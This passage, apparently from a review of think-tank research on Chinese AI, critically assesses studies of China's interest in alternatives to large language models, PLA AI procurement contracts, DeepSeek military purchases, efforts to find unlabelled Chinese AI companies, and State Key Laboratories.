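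The collection is harder to use as evidence of priorities. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences alone published 1,316 AI papers in CNKI in 2020, according to the 2022 report, so 850 papers from the whole country over five years may be a small share. But the team did not try to collect every relevant paper, so the share is unknown. A stronger study would run the same search on several countries and have experts judge the papers without knowing where they came from.

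### Alternatives to large language models

By 2025 Hannas, Chang and colleagues were arguing more specifically that American companies were betting too heavily on large language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT), while China was also investing in alternatives. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) collected doubts about these models from leading Chinese scientists. Zhu Songchun compared China's achievements with large language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is to reach the moon. Tang Jie, the founder of the language-model company Zhipu, expected larger models to keep improving but thought that human-level AI would also need to be "embodied in the world". Tang's opinion is perhaps more telling, because he builds the models he criticises, whereas Zhu runs an institute founded on the premise that they are a dead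 end.

The team then looked for the same doubts in published research. They searched for general AI together with language models and found 78 papers from 2021 onwards. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic, and an expert picked 24 of the other 63 as examples of work on the models' weaknesses. According to the note on the authors, Chou collects and analyses data for studies like this one, so his colleagues probably made these choices.

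Some of the 24 papers explore a different approach, such as networks that imitate the electrical spikes of brain cells. Others are ordinary research on language models, including a survey of how they learn from examples in a prompt and a paper on more efficient ways to adapt them to new tasks. Researchers may try to fix the faults of language models without looking for a replacement.

The official documents are mixed too. Beijing's 2023 plan for general AI called for "exploring new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired AI, but this was the last of five items in its section, and the other four were about large models. Hannas and colleagues never denied that China was investing heavily in such models. They recommended that the United States support a wider range of approaches, partly because they thought language models could not really reason. The models have become much better at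 reasoning since January 2025, so this part of their case is weaker now.

The report on Wuhan describes one possible alternative, embodied AI, which acts and learns through a physical body, such as a robot, or a simulated one. The Institute of Automation and Huawei were bringing AI into local industry there using a large computing centre, which reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024. An institute led by Peking University, with Zhu as chief scientist, was developing a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of software agents on which officials could test policies. Its developers also want to use it to monitor people's movements and give early warnings. Hannas and colleagues write that the developers expect AI to grow more general as it learns from this activity, and that they plan to extend the system to the rest of China.

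There is good evidence that both projects exist, but the evidence that either will lead to general AI comes mostly from the developers, officials and local media, who have reasons to promote the projects. Wuhan's work also overlaps with the American approach, because its computing centre hosts Zidong Taichu, a large generative model with a claimed 100 billion parameters.

In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) found similar ambitions across the country. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations joined the usual three authors for this report. Their best evidence is a series of official decisions. In March 2025, the premier included embodied AI in the government's annual work report for the first time, and that October the Communist Party's Central Committee made it a target for faster development. Beijing's city government planned to deploy about 10,000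 robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). A national guide to grading embodied AI put AGI at its final stage.

The research papers provide less evidence. In a search of the merged corpus and CNKI covering January 2022 to September 2025, the number of papers on embodied AI rose fairly steadily from mid-2023. Tsinghua University had the most, with 43, followed by Peking University with 26. These are very small numbers for universities that publish so much on AI. The search probably missed a lot of robotics research that does not use the term "embodied", and some of the rise may just be due to the term becoming fashionable.

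### Applications and general AI

Other analysts describe the same policies mainly as an attempt to put AI to use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, found that since January 2025 China had increasingly treated AI as an engine of economic growth and encouraged its spread at home. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), in *Embodied AI*, presented smart robots as a possible answer to China's sluggish economy and ageing population, and wrote that leadership in the field could "in theory" put the country ahead in the race to AGI. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, wrote that the benefits Chinese policymakers see in embodied AI include economic growth, economic and military power, and "(possibly)" AGI.

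Hannas and colleagues reply that this is a false choice, since influential Chinese scientists and officials see no contradiction between useful applications and AGI. A factory robot earns money and also collects data from which better AI can learn. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a focus on applications rules out an interest in AGI. But a city would buy much the same robots for its factories whether or not it cared about AGI, so the purchases are weak evidence that AGI is the goal. Hannas and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell how much of this research will speed up AGI and how much will only produce better robots.

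Spending would be a better guide to priorities than papers or speeches, but the reports contain little spending data that separates one route from another. The 2022 report lists national science foundation grants for brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces, worth $8.1 million in 2018 and $5.6 million in 2019. These figures come from incomplete data and exclude two unusually large grants, and the report notes that local money typically adds to such funding. Even so, the sums are small, and there is no matching figure for language models.

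China's most visible success since then has come from language models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The leaderboard covers only coding, but the result suggests that Chinese companies have come close to the best American ones by building language models, which Zhu considers a dead end. His alternatives may still matter if language models stop improving, but they have not yet produced a comparable result.

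## Records of companies, laboratories and military contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses the PLA's public contract notices to examine how much of its AI the PLA now gets from outside its traditional suppliers. The notices show what the PLA buys and from whom, which research papers do not. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military development.

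### Collecting the notices

The study covers 2,857 AI-related notices published between January 2023 and December 2024. Most announce the winner of a competitive tender and name up to three bidders. The rest announce purchases from a single supplier without competition.

The team first searched for notices that contained any of a long list of Chinese AI terms, then classified each result in two ways. They looked for words in the project title that pointed towards AI or away from it, such as "hospital" or "canteen", and they had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, assess the notice against a written definition. When the two methods gave different results, a person decided. GPT-4.1 mini then extracted the winner, the bidders and the prices.

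The definition was broad enough to include any notice that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that could run or carry them, or the collection, processing or labelling of data. The list of title words was broader still and included "software", "server" and "analysis", so a contract for an ordinary database could pass both tests. The team excluded medical projects, which made up a noticeable part of the military AI papers in the 2021 brief. McFaul and colleagues checked some of the language model's work by hand and call it accurate, but give no error rate. It is therefore hard to say how many of the contracts involved AI in a narrower sense.

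### Who won the contracts

At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. The team credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, then looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more. Based on what these organisations reported on their websites and in business registrations, the team sorted them into state-owned enterprises, which reported state ownership, research institutions, which were mostly universities, and "nontraditional vendors", which were all the other companies.

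| Supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Share of contracts | Known value | Share of known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | 26% | $242.9 million | 63% |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | 26% | $43.4 million | 11% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | 48% | $100.8 million | 26% |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the average value of the state firms' contracts and the proportion with no stated value. Private vendors won nearly half the contracts but only about a quarter of the money, because the average state-firm contract was worth more than four times as much as theirs.

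The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, the most of any single organisation, followed by China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, with 90. The Seven Sons won 114 between them. iFlytek Digital was the only private vendor to win 20 or more. Two-thirds of the 243 private vendors were founded after 2010, and 208 had less than $10 million in registered capital.

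The team did not classify the roughly 1,200 organisations that won only one contract, and the table leaves them out. They account for about 43 percent of the notices. Three-quarters of the organisations with two to nine contracts were private vendors. If the same is true of those with only one, private vendors won nearly 60 percent of all contracts, so the table probably understates their share by number.

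### Ties to the state

Nontraditional vendors can have ties to the state. iFlytek, a voice-recognition company under US sanctions, owned iFlytek Digital until 2021, and iFlytek executives were reportedly among the ultimate owners after the sale. Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone. Its founder came from a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the company. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so the study is better evidence that the PLA buys from companies outside the official state sector than that those companies are truly private.

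The results for universities are perhaps the most useful in practice. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates Chinese universities by the risk that working with them will help China's armed forces. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, it rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and had no rating for the other eight. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Even if the other data are incomplete, a single contract is enough to show that a university has a link to the military.

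### Secret contracts and missing details

The shares in the table are less reliable, because the study includes no secret contracts. According to McFaul and colleagues, state-owned companies are still largely protected from competition for major weapons. The PLA is probably least likely to publish these purchases, so the state firms' share of all military AI spending may be well above 63 percent. The $535.5 million total for all the notices is also not a usable estimate of that spending, because China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year.

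Missing prices matter less. About 27 percent of all the notices listed no price, compared with 36 percent of those for research institutions. If the contracts without prices were worth as much on average as the others in their category, the state firms' share of the money would fall only from 63 to 61 percent. The result would change more if buyers tended to omit the prices of unusually large contracts.

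The evidence that the PLA's AI purchases grew is fairly weak. Some notices from January to April 2023 are missing, so the team compared May to December of each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 percent, not the 16 percent the study reports. Their value rose by 12.5 percent. McFaul and colleagues conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its AI purchases, but the PLA may also have published a larger share of them. Two years of data also cannot show whether private vendors are winning a larger share of contracts than they did a decade ago.

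The study also found that private vendors and research institutions won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, and state firms won 63 percent. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the idea that state firms face little competition, though they warn that the data on losing bids are incomplete. A more basic problem is that the comparison covers only organisations that had won at least twice, so it excludes every company that bid repeatedly and never won. If private companies faced much worse odds, many of the losers would be missing from the figures.

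An award notice records the choice of a supplier, but not whether the supplier delivered, the product worked or any unit used it. The suggestion that private vendors may be speeding up the spread of AI through the PLA depends on all three. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul wrote a later CSET study, *China’s Military AI Wish List* (2026), without Chou. It uses thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years to examine what the PLA asks for.

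Bresnick told the *Wall Street Journal* that there was "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach" in US policy, according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. A news article on Magzter, a digital newsstand, reported that the PLA had drawn on universities and private companies more systematically than the US military did. The study cannot support that comparison because it contains no American contracts.

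### Contracts for DeepSeek tools

A month after the contract study, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published a similar finding about newer purchases. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) searched a PLA procurement platform for notices that mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose language models anyone can download. They found dozens from the previous six months and reported that private companies had won most of the contracts.

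This supports the CSET result to some extent, since the notices come from a later period and a different team collected them. But both teams relied on public notices, so they missed secret purchases. DeepSeek tools are also a favourable case for small companies, which can adapt a free model without building one, whereas drones and large command systems need much more capital. Cheung and Lau suggest that private firms react faster to new technology, which would explain why they did so well here without implying that they are overtaking state firms in general.

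Shanxi 100 Trust, one of the biggest winners, is privately owned but eligible for classified work, so some of the contracts missing from both studies may have gone to private companies. Cheung and Lau infer from its large hardware orders that traditional suppliers cannot meet the demand. That is possible, but the company may just have offered a better price.

### Finding AI companies on the Chinese web

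Chou had worked on a related problem four years earlier. Analysts often measure a country's AI industry by counting the companies that a commercial database labels as AI, which misses AI companies without the label. In February 2021 CSET and Amplyfi, a British AI company, published *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data*, an attempt to find the missing companies. Chou, Zachary Arnold and Ilya Rahkovsky wrote it with Joanne Boisson, Lorenzo Bongiovanni and Carrie Peelman of Amplyfi.

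They collected Chinese-language documents about technology and investment, nearly half of them from the news site 36Kr. One model picked out the names of organisations. A second, trained on about 3,900 example sentences, then used sentences containing both a name and an AI term to predict whether the organisation was involved in AI. Chinese speakers reviewed a selection of the results and looked up the companies in the Crunchbase and PEData databases.

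| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Documents | 235,000 |
| Apparent names of organisations | over 700,000 |
| Names that the second model linked to AI | about 30,000 |
| Names selected for human review | 3,156 |
| Distinct companies among them | 888 |
| Companies with an AI label or description in either database | 184 |
| Companies without one | 704 |

Nearly all of the 888 companies were in at least one database, but only 21 percent had an AI label or description there.

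The models made a lot of mistakes. In one test on unfamiliar text, 61 percent of the names that the first model marked as organisations were correct, and it found 71 percent of the organisations in the text. When Amplyfi checked 100 of the second model's positive results by hand, 64 were Chinese organisations involved in AI. The others included foreign companies, people, places and product names. Arnold and colleagues designed the second model to avoid false matches even if it missed some companies, but did not measure how many it missed.

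To test the main result, they checked 40 of the 704 unlabelled companies at random and found that 28, or 70 percent, were Chinese companies with meaningful AI activity. That implies about 490 overlooked companies, though with such a small sample the true number could easily be anywhere from 380 to 580. A note in the paper gives about 550, based on a rate of 79 percent. This may be a mix-up, since 79 percent is also the share of the 888 companies that had no AI label. Even if only 380 were overlooked, the databases would have labelled only about a third of the AI companies in the selection.

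The databases were not necessarily wrong. The model treated any involvement in AI alike, so the companies it found included Sichuan Changhong, an electronics maker that sold a voice-controlled television but that few investors would call an AI company. The reviewers also searched the database descriptions only for "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" or the Chinese equivalents, so a company described as a specialist in face recognition could count as unlabelled. Searching for more terms would probably have identified some of the unlabelled companies without any machine learning.

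AMPLYFI announced that the project had produced an "AI score" measuring how much an organisation developed or used AI. In the paper, the score is a much cruder measure, the share of web documents mentioning an organisation that also contain an AI term. The team used it only to help choose names for review. Arnold and colleagues call their selection criteria "extremely rough" and say they cannot rule out bias.

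### Laboratories, clusters and returning scientists

*Map of China's State Key Laboratory System* (Weinstein, Chou and colleagues, 2022), which CSET published in June 2022, shows where China's State Key Laboratories are and which institutions host them. The laboratories are an elite group of research centres that the government supports at universities, institutes and companies. The accompanying report, *China's State Key Laboratory System*, analyses their staff, management and foreign ties. It has the same authors except for Chou, whom they thank for suggestions.

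The report covers 469 laboratories, 285 run by government bodies and 184 by companies. Beijing has the most, with 132, followed by Shanghai with 45. Chinese media had counted 515 laboratories by the end of 2019, so the collection is probably about 90% complete. It is less helpful for studying AI, because the official classification uses broad fields such as biology and engineering and has no category for AI.

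Another CSET brief that month, *China's Industrial Clusters*, by Anna Puglisi and Chou, compared the locations of 17 government-backed biomedical clusters with those of four AI clusters. Only Beijing and Shanghai had both, though other clusters were in neighbouring cities. Puglisi and Chou note that proximity does not prove that researchers collaborate, and big cities tend to have a lot of both kinds of research anyway.

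Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024), in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, argue that the United States may lose less than people assume when Chinese scientists go home, because China already benefits from their work abroad. Their main example is Gao, a physicist who wrote many papers with colleagues at Chinese institutions while a professor at Brown University. They also cite research in which returning scientists published 30 percent less. More recent evidence suggests otherwise. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford brief on a 2026 working paper, reports that the quality of local collaborators' work, measured by citations, rose by about 15 percent within three years. Counting only the returnees' own papers would miss this benefit.
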